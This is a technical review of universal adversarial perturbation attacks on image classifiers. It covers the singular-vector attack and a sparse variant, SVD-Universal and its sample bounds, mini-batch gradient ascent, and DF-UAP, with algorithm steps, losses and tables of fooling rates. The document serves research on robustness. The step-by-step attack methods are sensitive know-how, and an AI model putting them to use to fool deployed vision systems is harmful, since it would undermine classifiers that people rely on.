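The difference between accuracy and fooling rate can't explain this result. This ResNet50 is wrong on 23.9% of clean images. Suppose the perturbation had a fooling rate of 44%, as in the original paper. Even if it changed the label on every image that the network already got wrong, it would still have to turn 20.1% of all images from right to wrong. For accuracy to fall by only 11.8 points, it would then have to correct at least 8.3% of all images, more than a third of the network's mistakes. That is implausible, so Çağatan and colleagues must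 have used a much weaker perturbation than the original, perhaps because they chose a poor layer.

### Why the fooling rate stops at 63%

Since the plateau starts at such small batches, sample size is no longer what limits the fooling rate. By then, the singular vector of the batch is probably close to that of the whole collection, and that vector fools the network on no more than about 63% of images. The attack maximises the disturbance of an early layer, which is only a rough substitute for changing labels. One sign of this is that the perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, while VGG-16's own perturbation fooled it on 52%.

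Attacks that work on the labels directly keep improving with more images. The 2017 attack reached 77.8% on VGG-19 with 10,000 images, and *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) lists later attacks that exceed 95% on the same network. Its table compares these attacks, which used 10,000 images, with the singular-vector attack, which used 64 and reached 52% and 60%. The table omits the number of images, so a reader could easily conclude that the singular-vector attack is simply bad.

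On VGG-19, a standard gradient attack overtakes the singular-vector attack somewhere between 64 and 500 images. With 500 images, it fooled the network on 75.7% of images in *Enhancing Generalization* and on 65.5% in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, both above the singular-vector attack's plateau. The crossover seems to come later on deeper networks. The same gradient attack fooled ResNet152 on only 23.4% of images in *Enhancing Generalization*, whereas Kuvshinova and colleagues got 35.9% from the singular-vector attack with half as many images.

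### A sparse version

Kuvshinova and colleagues also developed a version that changes only a few pixels, but by a large amount. It adds one step to the power method. After computing w = Aᵀu, the algorithm keeps only the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a large k and lowers it gradually, because starting at the final value makes the method less likely to converge. It can also keep whole patches of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 pixels instead of single pixels.

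They crafted the perturbation from 256 images and let it change 5% of the pixels by up to the full brightness range. For comparison, they ran the original, dense attack and a mini-batch gradient attack on the same networks, both with the usual bound of 10.

| Network | Sparse, 5% of pixels | Dense singular vector | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 94.8% | 35.9% | 15.1% |
| ResNet101 | 94.6% | 50.1% | 17.2% |
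| Wide ResNet101 | 94.4% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| DenseNet161 | 89.1% | 34.3% | 15.5% |
| Inception-V3 | 85.0% | 27.9% | 13.1% |
| ViT | 52.5% | 26.0% | 17.1% |
| DeiT | 43.4% | 31.1% | 19.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 37.1% | 34.4% | 16.4% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 15.2% | 13.5% | 8.2% |

ViT and DeiT are vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides the picture into patches. The attack was less effective against them and the EfficientNets than against the older designs.

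The sparse attack outperforms the dense one by a wide margin, but its perturbation is also much larger. On a 224-by-224 image, 5% is about 2,500 pixels. Shifting each of them by 255 in one colour channel gives a 2-norm of about 12,800, before any clipping to valid brightness values, compared with about 3,880 for the dense pattern. Kuvshinova and colleagues also measured how few pixels the sparse attack needed to match the dense one. On ResNet152 it needed 0.27%, or about 135 pixels, which by the same calculation gives a 2-norm of about 3,000. The two attacks therefore fool ResNet152 about equally often when their perturbations are similar in total size. The sparse attack's advantage is that it can use a much larger perturbation while leaving 95% of the picture untouched, so a person can still recognise the object, although the altered pixels are easy to see.

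Tuning it also took far longer than the original attack's run of about a minute. For each of the nine networks, Kuvshinova and colleagues tried six values of q, ten values of another setting and three patch sizes. This took 765 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about 85 hours per network. They compared the settings on another 5,000 images, nearly twenty times as many as they used to compute the perturbations.

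## One direction from 64 per-image attacks, and a bound on the sample

SVD-Universal, which Kamath and colleagues proposed in 2020 and revised in 2022, runs an ordinary per-image attack on a few dozen images and extracts the single direction that best fits the resulting perturbations. It has no layer to choose or q to tune. Kamath and colleagues also proved a bound on how many images the method needs, whereas Khrulkov and Oseledets had only assumed that a small batch would be enough for theirs.

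### From 64 perturbations to one

The attack has five steps:

1. Run a per-image attack on each of n images.
2. Divide each perturbation by its 2-norm, which leaves n unit vectors u₁, …, uₙ.
3. Stack them as the rows of a matrix, with one column per pixel value.
4. Compute the matrix's singular value decomposition and take the top right singular vector, v.
5. Multiply v by the desired 2-norm.

The vector v is the unit vector that maximises

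(u₁·v)² + (u₂·v)² + … + (uₙ·v)²

Each uᵢ·v is the cosine of the angle between v and one image's attack direction, so v has the highest average squared cosine of any direction. v is the ordinary singular vector, the case p = q = 2 of the (p,q)-singular vectors used in the previous attack, and standard software finds it efficiently.

Suppose three images with two pixel values each have attack directions (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) and (−1, 0). The top singular vector v is (1, 0). Its squared cosines with the three directions are 0.64, 0.64 and 1, an average of 0.76. The third image contributes the most to this average even though its attack direction is opposite to v, because squaring removes the minus sign. Adding v to every image would push the third one away from its decision boundary.

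Kamath and colleagues tried three per-image attacks, which were the plain gradient of the loss, the fast gradient sign method (which keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient), and DeepFool. The attacker needs the weights of the whole network to compute them, because the first two use gradients of the loss and DeepFool uses gradients of the class scores. The singular-vector attack needs only the weights of the first layers. Kamath and colleagues describe their method as needing no details of the model, but this is true only of steps 2 to 5.

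### Why the extra computing is small

An attack that uses the gradient or its sign takes one gradient pass per image, so 64 images take 64 passes. DeepFool takes about ten passes per image, or around 640 in total. The attacks on different images are independent, so a graphics processor can run them as one batch. The 2017 algorithm can't batch its DeepFool calls this way because each call depends on the result of the previous ones.

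The matrix has 150,528 columns but only 64 rows, so the decomposition is easy. Software can compute the inner product of every pair of rows, find the top eigenvector of the resulting 64-by-64 table, and sum the rows using the eigenvector's entries as weights. The inner products take about 0.3 billion multiplications, roughly 2% of one forward run through VGG16. With 1,024 images they would take about 79 billion, or five forward runs, which is still small compared with 1,024 gradient passes.

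Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, timed nearly the same method on a network that recognises types of radio signal. With 50 crafting inputs, stacking the normalised gradients and finding the top singular vector took 0.3 seconds on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. The 2017 attack took between 20.5 and 30.5 seconds, depending on the size of the perturbation, and was less effective. The radio inputs had only 256 entries, so these times don't apply to photographs. The method would probably still be much faster on photographs, because it computes one gradient per input instead of repeatedly searching for a perturbation.

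### A bound on the fooling rate

Let λ (lambda) be the average squared cosine between v and the attack directions, taken over all natural images rather than a sample. It lies between 0 and 1 and was 0.76 in the toy example. Formally, λ is the top eigenvalue of the matrix M = E[u uᵀ], where u is the attack direction of a random image, and v is the corresponding eigenvector.

Let ε be the 2-norm of the largest perturbation that the per-image attack makes on any image, and choose any δ between 0 and √λ. (This δ is a threshold for cosines and has nothing to do with the δ in the definition of a universal perturbation.) Theorem 1 of Kamath and colleagues states that a perturbation along v with a 2-norm of ε/δ satisfies

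fooling rate ≥ fooling rate of the per-image attack − (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²)

In the proof, an image is aligned if the absolute cosine between its attack direction and v is at least δ. The squared cosine is at most 1 for aligned images and less than δ² for all others. For the average to reach λ, the share of images that are not aligned can be at most (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²). On an aligned image, moving ε/δ along v covers at least ε along that image's own attack direction, and a distance of at most ε is enough for the per-image attack. So the universal perturbation can fail only on images that are not aligned.

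With λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the loss is 0.1/0.75, or about 13 percentage points. A per-image attack that fools the network on 95% of images therefore yields a universal perturbation that fools it on at least about 82%, at twice the norm. With λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, the loss is 0.8/0.91, or 88 points, so the same attack guarantees a universal fooling rate of only 7%, at more than three times the norm.

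| λ | δ | Norm, as a multiple of ε | Guaranteed rate from a 95% attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 14% |

A larger perturbation can't make up for a low λ. The loss is always more than 1 − λ, so at λ = 0.2 the guarantee stays below 15% however large the perturbation is.

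The theorem is therefore useful only if λ is close to 1. As evidence, Kamath and colleagues plot the singular values of attack directions for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, which fall steeply after the first few. But they would also fall steeply if λ were 0.2 and the next eigenvalues were 0.1 and 0.05. Kamath and colleagues point out that the proof extends to the case where several directions together dominate. However, the theorem then describes a subspace in which different images may need different vectors, and a universal attacker has to choose one.

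### The half-space condition

The proof assumes that an image changes its label whenever it moves far enough in its own attack direction, regardless of how it moves in other directions. The per-image attack crosses the decision boundary at some point, and a flat surface through that point, perpendicular to the attack direction, divides the space in two. The theorem requires the network to give every point in the half-space beyond that surface a different label from the original image.

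This fits DeepFool best, because DeepFool stops at the boundary and its perturbation is roughly perpendicular to it. A gradient step has neither property in general, and keeping only the signs of the gradient changes the direction further. The theorem is therefore a weaker justification for the two versions of the attack that need less computing.

Kamath and colleagues call the condition reasonable in a small neighbourhood of the image, but a universal perturbation often moves the image well outside that neighbourhood. Its norm is ε/δ, and ε is set by the image in the distribution that is hardest to fool. The perturbation therefore pushes a typical image far past its own decision boundary, where the network could in principle return to the original label.

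They also appeal to the curvature that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured. If the boundary bends towards the image, the region with the original label lies entirely on the near side of the flat surface, and the condition holds. However, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assumed such curvature only for most directions within a certain subspace. The theorem's condition covers every direction with a large enough component along the attack direction, so their measurements only partly support the condition.

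### One sign for every image

The theorem gives the perturbation as ±(ε/δ)v, and the proof allows the sign to differ between images. A universal perturbation, however, must use the same sign for every image. Adding v moves an image towards its boundary if the image's attack direction has a positive cosine with v, and subtracting v does so if the cosine is negative.

One of the two signs must work for at least half of the images the theorem covers, but it may work for only half. In the example with λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the guarantee falls from 82% to 41%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe a worst case in which a classifier has two equally common labels and a flat boundary. Every image can cross the boundary along the same line, but half must go one way and half the other, so no fixed vector can fool more than half of them.

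*Universal Adversarial Directions* (Choi and Farnia, 2022) shows that the sign problem is built into the method. For small perturbations, the top singular vector of the gradients is the best direction for an attacker who fixes a direction but chooses the size and sign separately for each image. If every image must receive the same vector, the best choice is the average gradient. In the toy example, the average of the three directions is (0.2, 0), which lies along v and also gives the sign. With real images, the average gradient and the top singular vector can point in different directions.

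In practice, fixing the sign seems to lower the fooling rate only slightly. Choi and Farnia tested both kinds of attacker on six ImageNet networks, with perturbations of 10% of the average image's 2-norm. Fooling rates were between 90.0% and 96.7% when the attacker could choose the size and sign freely, and between 87.2% and 93.6% when both were fixed. The rate fell by at most 3.7 percentage points on any network.

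Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, found a similar result for neural networks that correct transmission errors. Their derivation also lets each received signal have its own size and sign, but the perturbation they applied had a fixed direction and sign. One decoder normally failed on about one message in 2,200. It failed on one in 150 with this perturbation and one in 360 with a universal perturbation computed by gradient ascent.

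Curvature may be the reason. If the boundary bends around an image on both sides, moving far enough along either v or −v crosses it, so the sign matters less. An attacker can also try both signs on the 64 crafting images with only 128 forward passes.

### How many images fix the direction

The attacker computes v from a sample, so the result differs from the v in Theorem 1. Theorem 2 of Kamath and colleagues limits the difference. It states that

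m = O(r log d / ε²)

randomly drawn images are enough to bring the computed unit vector within a distance of ε/γ of the true one, up to its sign, with constant probability. The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the number of crafting images.
- d is the number of pixel values, 150,528 here, and its natural logarithm is about 11.9.
- r is the intrinsic dimension of M, defined as the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest. The attack directions are unit vectors, so the eigenvalues sum to 1 and r = 1/λ.
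- ε is the allowed error in estimating M, as a fraction of λ. It is unrelated to the norm ε in Theorem 1.
- γ (gamma) is the eigenvalue gap. The second eigenvalue of M must be at most (1 − γ)λ, and ε must be smaller than γ.

The constant in the O notation does not depend on the data's dimension. The attacker needs somewhat more images for a higher probability of success.

The proof first uses a general result on random matrices to show that an average over m images estimates M to within ελ. It then bounds the error in v using the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far an eigenvector can turn when its matrix changes slightly. The gap matters because if two directions fit the attack directions almost equally well, a small change in the sample can change which one fits better.

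The number of pixels has little effect on the number of images needed. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many entries as a CIFAR-10 picture, but log d is only about one and a half times as large. Precision has a larger effect, since halving ε quadruples the number of images.

Because of the hidden constant, the theorem doesn't give an actual number of images. Lei and colleagues proved a similar bound with explicit constants. It requires only that the vectors have limited length, so it also covers unit attack directions. The table shows how many images each bound requires to get within about 30 degrees of the true v, assuming a hidden constant of 1 for Theorem 2 and a success probability of 90% for Lei and colleagues' bound.

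| λ | Second eigenvalue | r | γ | Theorem 2, constant set to 1 | Explicit bound of Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 67 | 3,100 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 950 | 200,000 |

The 67 in the first row depends entirely on setting an unknown constant to 1, so its closeness to the 64 images used in the experiments does not confirm that 64 are enough. With explicit constants, the bound gives no guarantee for 64 images in either row.

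Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the attack works with fewer images in their experiments than their bounds require. They think a sharper analysis could use more properties of the images and of M. The bounds have to hold for every set of attack directions with the same λ and γ, including sets that real photographs may never produce.

The bound also guarantees more than an attacker needs. Suppose two directions have almost equal eigenvalues and each fools the network on a third of all images. A small sample may then give either direction or a mixture of the two, so it may not recover v, but the attack may work about as well in every case.

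### What 64 images achieve

Kamath and colleagues drew their 64 crafting images from the ImageNet validation set and measured fooling rates on that set. They ran the 2017 attack on the same images and rescaled its perturbation to the same 2-norms as their own, so the test compares directions.

| Network | 2-norm | Gradient | Gradient sign | DeepFool | 2017 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 18 | 12% | 10% | 12% | 11% |
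| VGG16 | 32 | 19% | 17% | 20% | 20% |
| VGG16 | 64 | 34% | 31% | 37% | 36% |
| VGG19 | 18 | 13% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| VGG19 | 32 | 21% | 17% | 19% | 19% |
| VGG19 | 64 | 38% | 30% | 33% | 31% |
| ResNet50 | 18 | 10% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| ResNet50 | 32 | 16% | 14% | 17% | 16% |
| ResNet50 | 64 | 28% | 24% | 29% | 28% |

The plain gradient did about as well as DeepFool on average, so an attacker has little reason to run DeepFool's extra passes. The sign of the gradient did worst in every row.

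These norms are on a different scale from the ones given earlier for other attacks. Kamath and colleagues state that their pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the average image has a 2-norm of 450. These can't both be true, because an image with 150,528 values between 0 and 1 has a 2-norm of at most 388. The 450 probably applies after PyTorch's standard preprocessing, which subtracts an average for each colour channel from the 0-to-1 values and divides the result by about 0.225. If so, a norm of 64 corresponds to about 3,700 on the scale from 0 to 255, a norm of 32 to about 1,800, and a norm of 18 to about 1,000.

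The paper's abstract calls the fooling rates comparable to those of the best universal attacks. For the 2017 attack, that is true only when it is also limited to 64 images, and both attacks are weak with so few. With 10,000 images and a 2-norm of 2,000, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled VGG-16 on 90.3% of the validation set. SVD-Universal's rate was 20% at a norm of 32, which is nearly as large once the two norms are converted to the same scale. Matching the norms at 4% of the average image's norm widens the gap, because SVD-Universal's norm is then 18 and its rate is 12%. Random noise of that relative size fooled CaffeNet on 10% of images in the 2017 experiments.

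SVD-Universal also does worse than the singular-vector attack, which uses 64 images as well. The first version of the paper listed that attack's rates in the same table, but Kamath and colleagues removed them in the revision. At the usual bound of 10, the singular-vector attack's pattern has a 2-norm of about 3,880, close to the converted 3,700. At roughly equal size, SVD-Universal's best rates are 15 to 22 percentage points lower, but it doesn't need tuning.

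The measured rates are also weak evidence about λ. DeepFool's perturbations on CaffeNet averaged 0.27% of an image's 2-norm, or about 135 on the scale from 0 to 255. Suppose that VGG16 is similar, that no image needs more than ten times this average, and that λ is 0.9. Theorem 1 would then guarantee a fooling rate of about 88% at a norm of 3,700, or 44% if the attacker must use one sign for every image and picks the better one. The DeepFool version reached 37% on VGG16 and less on the other two networks. Perhaps λ is well below 0.9, the half-space condition often fails, or the experiment used the worse of the two signs.

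Choi and Farnia's results are hard to reconcile with these. They also used the top singular vector of the gradients, and with a fixed size and sign it fooled VGG-19 on 92.2% of images at 10% of the average image norm, while Kamath and colleagues got 38% at 14%. Choi and Farnia did not normalise the gradients, so images with large gradients counted for more, and they computed the direction from mini-batches of training data. These choices seem unlikely to explain the whole difference, and the two groups may have measured image norms on different scales.

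Kamath and colleagues found that directions computed from 64 images worked as well as those from 128 or 1,024, for all three networks and all three per-image attacks. On CIFAR-10, 100 images did about as well as 500 or 10,000. So an attacker who has 64 photographs can't strengthen this attack by collecting more.

The likely reason is that SVD-Universal computes every attack direction at the clean image and never checks what happens after adding v. The 2017 algorithm can use each additional image to correct failures that remain after the earlier ones. With 64 images it has few such corrections to make, and the two methods perform about equally well.

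## Mini-batch gradient ascent: the same images in a fraction of the time

SVD-Universal computes every gradient at a clean picture. Shafahi and colleagues released an attack in 2018 (published at AAAI in 2020) that instead computes gradients at the perturbed pictures and recomputes them after every change to the perturbation. At each step, it adds the current perturbation to a batch of images, then changes the perturbation slightly to raise their average loss. Later papers call it SPGD, for stochastic projected gradient descent, although it increases the loss. With the same 5,000 ImageNet pictures, it did more damage than the 2017 attack and took between a sixth and a twentieth of the time.

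### One update

The attacker looks for the v that solves

maximise (1/N) Σ loss(xᵢ + v) subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ 10

The loss is the same one that ordinary training minimises. Here the network's weights stay fixed and v changes instead:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Add v to every image in the next batch and compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to v.
3. Add 1 to each entry of v where the gradient is positive and subtract 1 where it is negative.
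4. Clip every entry to the range from −10 to 10.
5. Go on to the next batch, and stop after a fixed number of epochs.

Suppose a batch has three images with two pixel values each, v is (10, −3), and the three gradients are (0.5, 0.1), (−0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.1). Their average is (0.2, 0.1), so both entries of v go up by 1, to (11, −2), and clipping gives (10, −2). Lowering the first entry would have raised the second image's loss more, but the other two images' gradients outweigh its gradient in the average.

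Using only the sign moves every pixel value by the same amount, however small its gradient. Shafahi and colleagues compared this with other update rules on a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, with 5,000 crafting images and a bound of 8. The network classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 42.6% with steps along the raw gradient, 13.8% with the sign rule, and 13.3% with Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each entry. It was lowest, at 13.1%, with raw gradients and momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps. The sign rule and Adam were less sensitive to the step size, so they need less tuning. Shafahi and colleagues used the sign rule on ImageNet.

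They also point out that stochastic gradient methods have convergence guarantees if the step size shrinks over time. Those guarantees don't quite cover the attack they ran, which used the sign of the gradient and a fixed step size of 1. This matters little in practice because the attack stops after a set number of epochs.

The attacker needs the weights of the whole network, but not necessarily labelled photographs. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* uses the network's own predictions on the clean images as labels. To push images into one chosen class, the attacker lowers the loss for that class instead of raising it for the original one. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) computes its perturbations this way from a small set of images, and uses this method because it is simple, although others have higher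 success rates.

### Capping the loss

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right label. The loss is 0.11 at p = 0.9 and 2.3 at p = 0.1. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a single image can dominate the average loss.

Suppose there are ten crafting images. Perturbation A raises the loss on one of them to 30 (p is about one in ten trillion) and leaves the other nine at p = 0.9. Perturbation B lowers p to 0.1 on all ten, and on each image some other label has a higher probability.

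| | Images fooled | Average loss | Average loss, capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 1 of 10 | 3.09 | 0.99 |
| Perturbation B | 10 of 10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

An attack that maximises the plain average loss would select A over B. Shafahi and colleagues cap each image's loss at 9, which puts B well ahead.

The cap also changes how much each image affects the updates. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the right label's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. This is 0.1 for an image the network still classifies correctly with 90% confidence and almost 1 for an image that already fools it. Without a cap, the images that already fool the network therefore tend to affect the updates more than those that don't. With the cap, an image whose loss exceeds 9 has zero gradient and stops affecting the updates until its loss falls below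 9 again. The 2017 algorithm also skips images that fool the network, but it does so as soon as the label changes. A loss of 9 corresponds to p of about 1 in 8,100, which leaves a wide margin in case later updates raise p again.

In tests on Inception-V3 with five random sets of crafting images, capping the loss at 9 gave a stronger attack than leaving it uncapped. The exact form of the loss seems less important. *Enhancing Generalization* ran the attack with the capped loss and with a loss computed directly from the class scores, and the fooling rates differed by less than two percentage points on each of five networks.

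### The test on 5,000 images

Shafahi and colleagues compared the two methods directly by running the 2017 researchers' code and their own attack on the same 5,000 training images, for ten epochs each, with a bound of 10.

| | InceptionV1 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy, clean images | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Validation accuracy, 2017 attack | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Validation accuracy, gradient ascent | 19.8% | 22.5% |
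| Time, 2017 attack | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time, gradient ascent | 482 s | 953 s |

Mini-batch gradient ascent cut the time for the attack on InceptionV1 from two and three-quarter hours to eight minutes. The speed-up was about 20 times on InceptionV1 and 6 times on VGG16. The paper's abstract gives the average, 13, but an average of two such different results is not much of a guide to the speed-up on a third network. The new attack overfit slightly, leaving InceptionV1 with 28% of its original accuracy on the validation images and 22% on the training images.

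*Fast-UAP* gives evidence that more than ten epochs would not have let the 2017 attack catch up with gradient ascent. It ran the 2017 attack with 10,000 images until the fooling rate stopped rising. On VGG-16 that happened at 77.3%, compared with the 93.5% that *Enhancing Generalization* reports for gradient ascent with the same number of images. On GoogLeNet the two figures are closer, at 87.0% and 90.7%. When *Enhancing Generalization* tested both attacks itself on five networks, gradient ascent fooled between 90.7% and 96.0% of images and the 2017 attack between 74.5% and 86.5%.

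Gradient ascent also outperformed the 2017 attack on datasets other than ImageNet. With 5,000 images and ten epochs, it cut the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 13.9%, compared with 20.0% for the 2017 attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it cut a small network's accuracy from 99.3% to 5.7%, compared with 24.9% for the 2017 attack. However, the perturbation bound on MNIST was 76.5, so the pattern would have been plainly visible.

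### Where the speed comes from

Gradient ascent needs 50,000 gradient passes for ten epochs over 5,000 images. The 2017 attack also makes 50,000 visits to images, and each visit to an image it has not yet fooled requires a DeepFool call of roughly ten passes. If v fools half of the images for most of the run, the 2017 attack needs about 250,000 passes, five times as many as gradient ascent.

Making a fifth as many passes would explain nearly all of the speed-up on VGG16, but it leaves a factor of four unexplained on InceptionV1. The rest is probably due to batching, because InceptionV1 needs only about a tenth of VGG16's arithmetic per image, so a graphics processor that handles one image at a time is mostly idle. The running times fit this explanation. The 2017 attack took longer on InceptionV1 than on VGG16, while gradient ascent took half as long on InceptionV1 as on VGG16.

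This is a rough reconstruction, because nobody counted the DeepFool calls. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of batching. Its five data sets contain loan applications, ordinary network traffic, traffic from medical devices, and sensor readings from a water treatment plant and a water distribution plant, but no images. Each record has between 45 and 123 numbers, compared with 150,528 for a photograph, and the classifier chooses between two labels.

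Such records must follow rules. For instance, a debt-to-income ratio must match the debt and the income, and a perturbation that breaks this rule is easy to detect. The attack, CAPX, adds a penalty to its objective for every record that still gets the right label and for every broken rule, and can raise the penalties for failures that persist. Each iteration takes one gradient step on the total over all records.

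Nishad and colleagues gave the 2017 attack 30 passes through the data with up to 20 DeepFool steps per record, and gave CAPX 600 iterations to match. With 400 records, either attack computes at most 240,000 gradients of the classifier. The 2017 attack has to compute them in sequence, while CAPX computes 400 at a time. These are the times on an NVIDIA RTX A4500:

| Data | 2017 attack | CAPX | Ratio |
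|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 883 s | 18.5 s | 48 |
| Network traffic | 388 s | 7.3 s | 53 |
| Medical-device traffic | 337 s | 3.6 s | 93 |
| Water treatment | 284 s | 2.6 s | 108 |
| Water distribution | 395 s | 3.3 s | 121 |

Since the 2017 attack had no larger a budget of gradients, nearly all of this gap must come from running them in parallel. (The success rates are less informative. CAPX succeeded on between 3% and 75% of test records and the 2017 attack on almost none, but a success counted only if the record still obeyed the rules, which the 2017 attack ignores.)

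They also varied the number of records from 100 to 400. The running time of the 2017 attack rose steeply, as expected, since its number of sequential steps can quadruple from 60,000 to 240,000. CAPX's time grew much more slowly because it makes 600 updates for any sample size.

That last result is unlikely to carry over to photographs. A graphics processor can handle a few hundred short records at once, but a few hundred photographs can fill it, and beyond that point doubling the number of images doubles the time. For photographs, the speed-ups of 6 and 20 on ImageNet are a better guide than those of 48 to 121. Gradient ascent also takes about 50,000 gradient passes, while the one-minute singular-vector run takes the equivalent of about 700. Gradient ascent was still fast enough for Shafahi and colleagues to train ImageNet networks against universal perturbations, updating the perturbation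 along with the weights.

### Speeding up the older loop

Other researchers kept the 2017 algorithm and tried to make it faster. *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) takes a batch of images on which the current perturbation does not fool the network, computes a push for each with the one-step fast gradient sign method instead of DeepFool, and updates the perturbation. This is close to gradient ascent. The main difference is that it takes the sign of each image's gradient separately, so an image with a tiny gradient counts as much as one with a large gradient.

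*Fast Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, a different paper from *Fast-UAP*, extends DeepFool to process a whole batch. It reports that this is more efficient than the 2017 algorithm, with nearly the same fooling rate. This suggests that batching alone explains the speed of gradient ascent but not its higher fooling rates, which probably come from what the attack maximises. DeepFool stops as soon as an image crosses the boundary, while gradient ascent keeps increasing the loss until it reaches the cap.

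*Fast-UAP* saves time by choosing its pushes by direction, but it still handles one image at a time. When run until it stopped improving, it reached 84.5% on VGG-16, compared with 77.3% for the older attack and 93.5% for gradient ascent elsewhere.

The one-at-a-time loop is still used, at least outside image classification. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) uses it with DeepFool against networks that identify radio transmitters, partly because DeepFool gives the same perturbation under the same conditions. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) attacks a system that detects network intrusions and replaces DeepFool with a single gradient step per sample. This takes fewer passes through the network, but the samples must still be processed in sequence because each step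 depends on the one before.

### More images than classes

Shafahi and colleagues also varied the number of images used to craft the perturbation on Inception-V3, which has a clean accuracy of 78%. They found that the attack became much stronger with more than 1,000 images, the number of classes in ImageNet.

Smaller samples got more epochs (100 for 500 images, 40 for 1,000 or 2,000, and 10 for larger samples), so the runs with 500 and 5,000 images used the same number of gradient passes. Less computing therefore can't explain why the smaller sample did worse.

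The attack doesn't seem to need images from every class. If the images are drawn at random, 1,000 of them cover only about 630 classes and 2,000 cover about 865, which leaves many classes missing at the threshold where the attack becomes strong. A proper test would hold the number of images fixed and vary the number of classes among them.

Results on other networks also suggest that the attack doesn't always need at least as many images as there are classes. In *Enhancing Generalization*, gradient ascent fooled AlexNet on 92.4% of the validation set with 500 images and 96.0% with 10,000. On ResNet152, the rates were 23.4% and 90.8%. Both networks have 1,000 classes, and the attack ran for 20 epochs in every case, so the number of images needed depends heavily on the network. Inception-V3, where 500 images were too few, is a deep network like ResNet152.

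## Ten images, or images of the wrong kind

With only ten crafting images, a gradient attack by Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) fooled VGG16 on 87.1% of the test images. The attack, which later papers call DF-UAP, could also use photographs from collections unrelated to ImageNet, though it then needed many more of them. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* bases the attack on the idea that a universal perturbation is itself a strong feature and that the photographs act like noise around it.

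### Which input decides the label

Zhang, Benz and colleagues gave VGG19 a photograph, a perturbation, and the sum of the two, and recorded the network's 1,000 class scores for each. They computed the Pearson correlation between the scores for the sum and the scores for each part. The correlation is 1 if the two lists of scores rise and fall together exactly, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

To check that this correlation is informative, they first added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 random pairs. The network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs for 445 pairs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph had the higher correlation.

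One of the examples in the paper's *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* is a photograph of a lorikeet, a small parrot:

| Added to the photograph | Label of the sum (confidence) | Correlation with the photograph's scores | Correlation with the scores of what was added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | lorikeet (100%) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
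| Universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" | sea lion (100%) | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Universal perturbation with no target | Yorkshire terrier (6%) | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Per-image perturbation aimed at "sea lion" | sea lion (8%) | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Per-image perturbation with no target | macaw (50%) | 0.95 | −0.01 |

With the sea lion pattern added, the scores barely depend on the lorikeet photograph, which has even less influence than random noise has in the first row. With a per-image perturbation, the scores still follow the photograph, and the perturbation works only in combination with the picture it was made for.

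The 0.95 correlation may be inflated, because Pearson correlation gives a lot of weight to extreme values and this attack is designed to drive one score very high. However, the untargeted pattern has no such peak (its top label got only 6% confidence), and its correlation is still 0.84.

Some photographs don't act like noise. VGG19 still labelled one picture of a pineapple "pineapple" with 99.9% confidence after the researchers added the sea lion pattern, and its scores followed the photograph (0.85) much more than the pattern (0.28). The same picture also determined the label when they added it to a photograph of a jeep. This suggests that universal perturbations fail on images with unusually strong features.

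### The loss function

If photographs are only background, an attacker should be able to build the pattern on almost any of them. Write Cᵢ for the network's score for class i and t for the target class. For each crafting image x, DF-UAP minimises

L = max( R − Cₜ(x + v), −κ ), with κ = 10

Here R is the highest score of any class other than t on the perturbed image. If R is 12 and the score for "sea lion" is 3, the loss is 9. Once the "sea lion" score exceeds R by more than 10, the loss stays at −10 and the image stops affecting the updates. The cap that Shafahi and colleagues put on their loss has a similar effect.

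The attack also ignores the gradient of R, so each update is designed only to raise the target's score. Zhang, Benz and colleagues say that this version generally works best. In their results for "sea lion", it had a higher fooling rate on all five networks, but the version that also lowers the rival's score put more images into the target class on three of the five.

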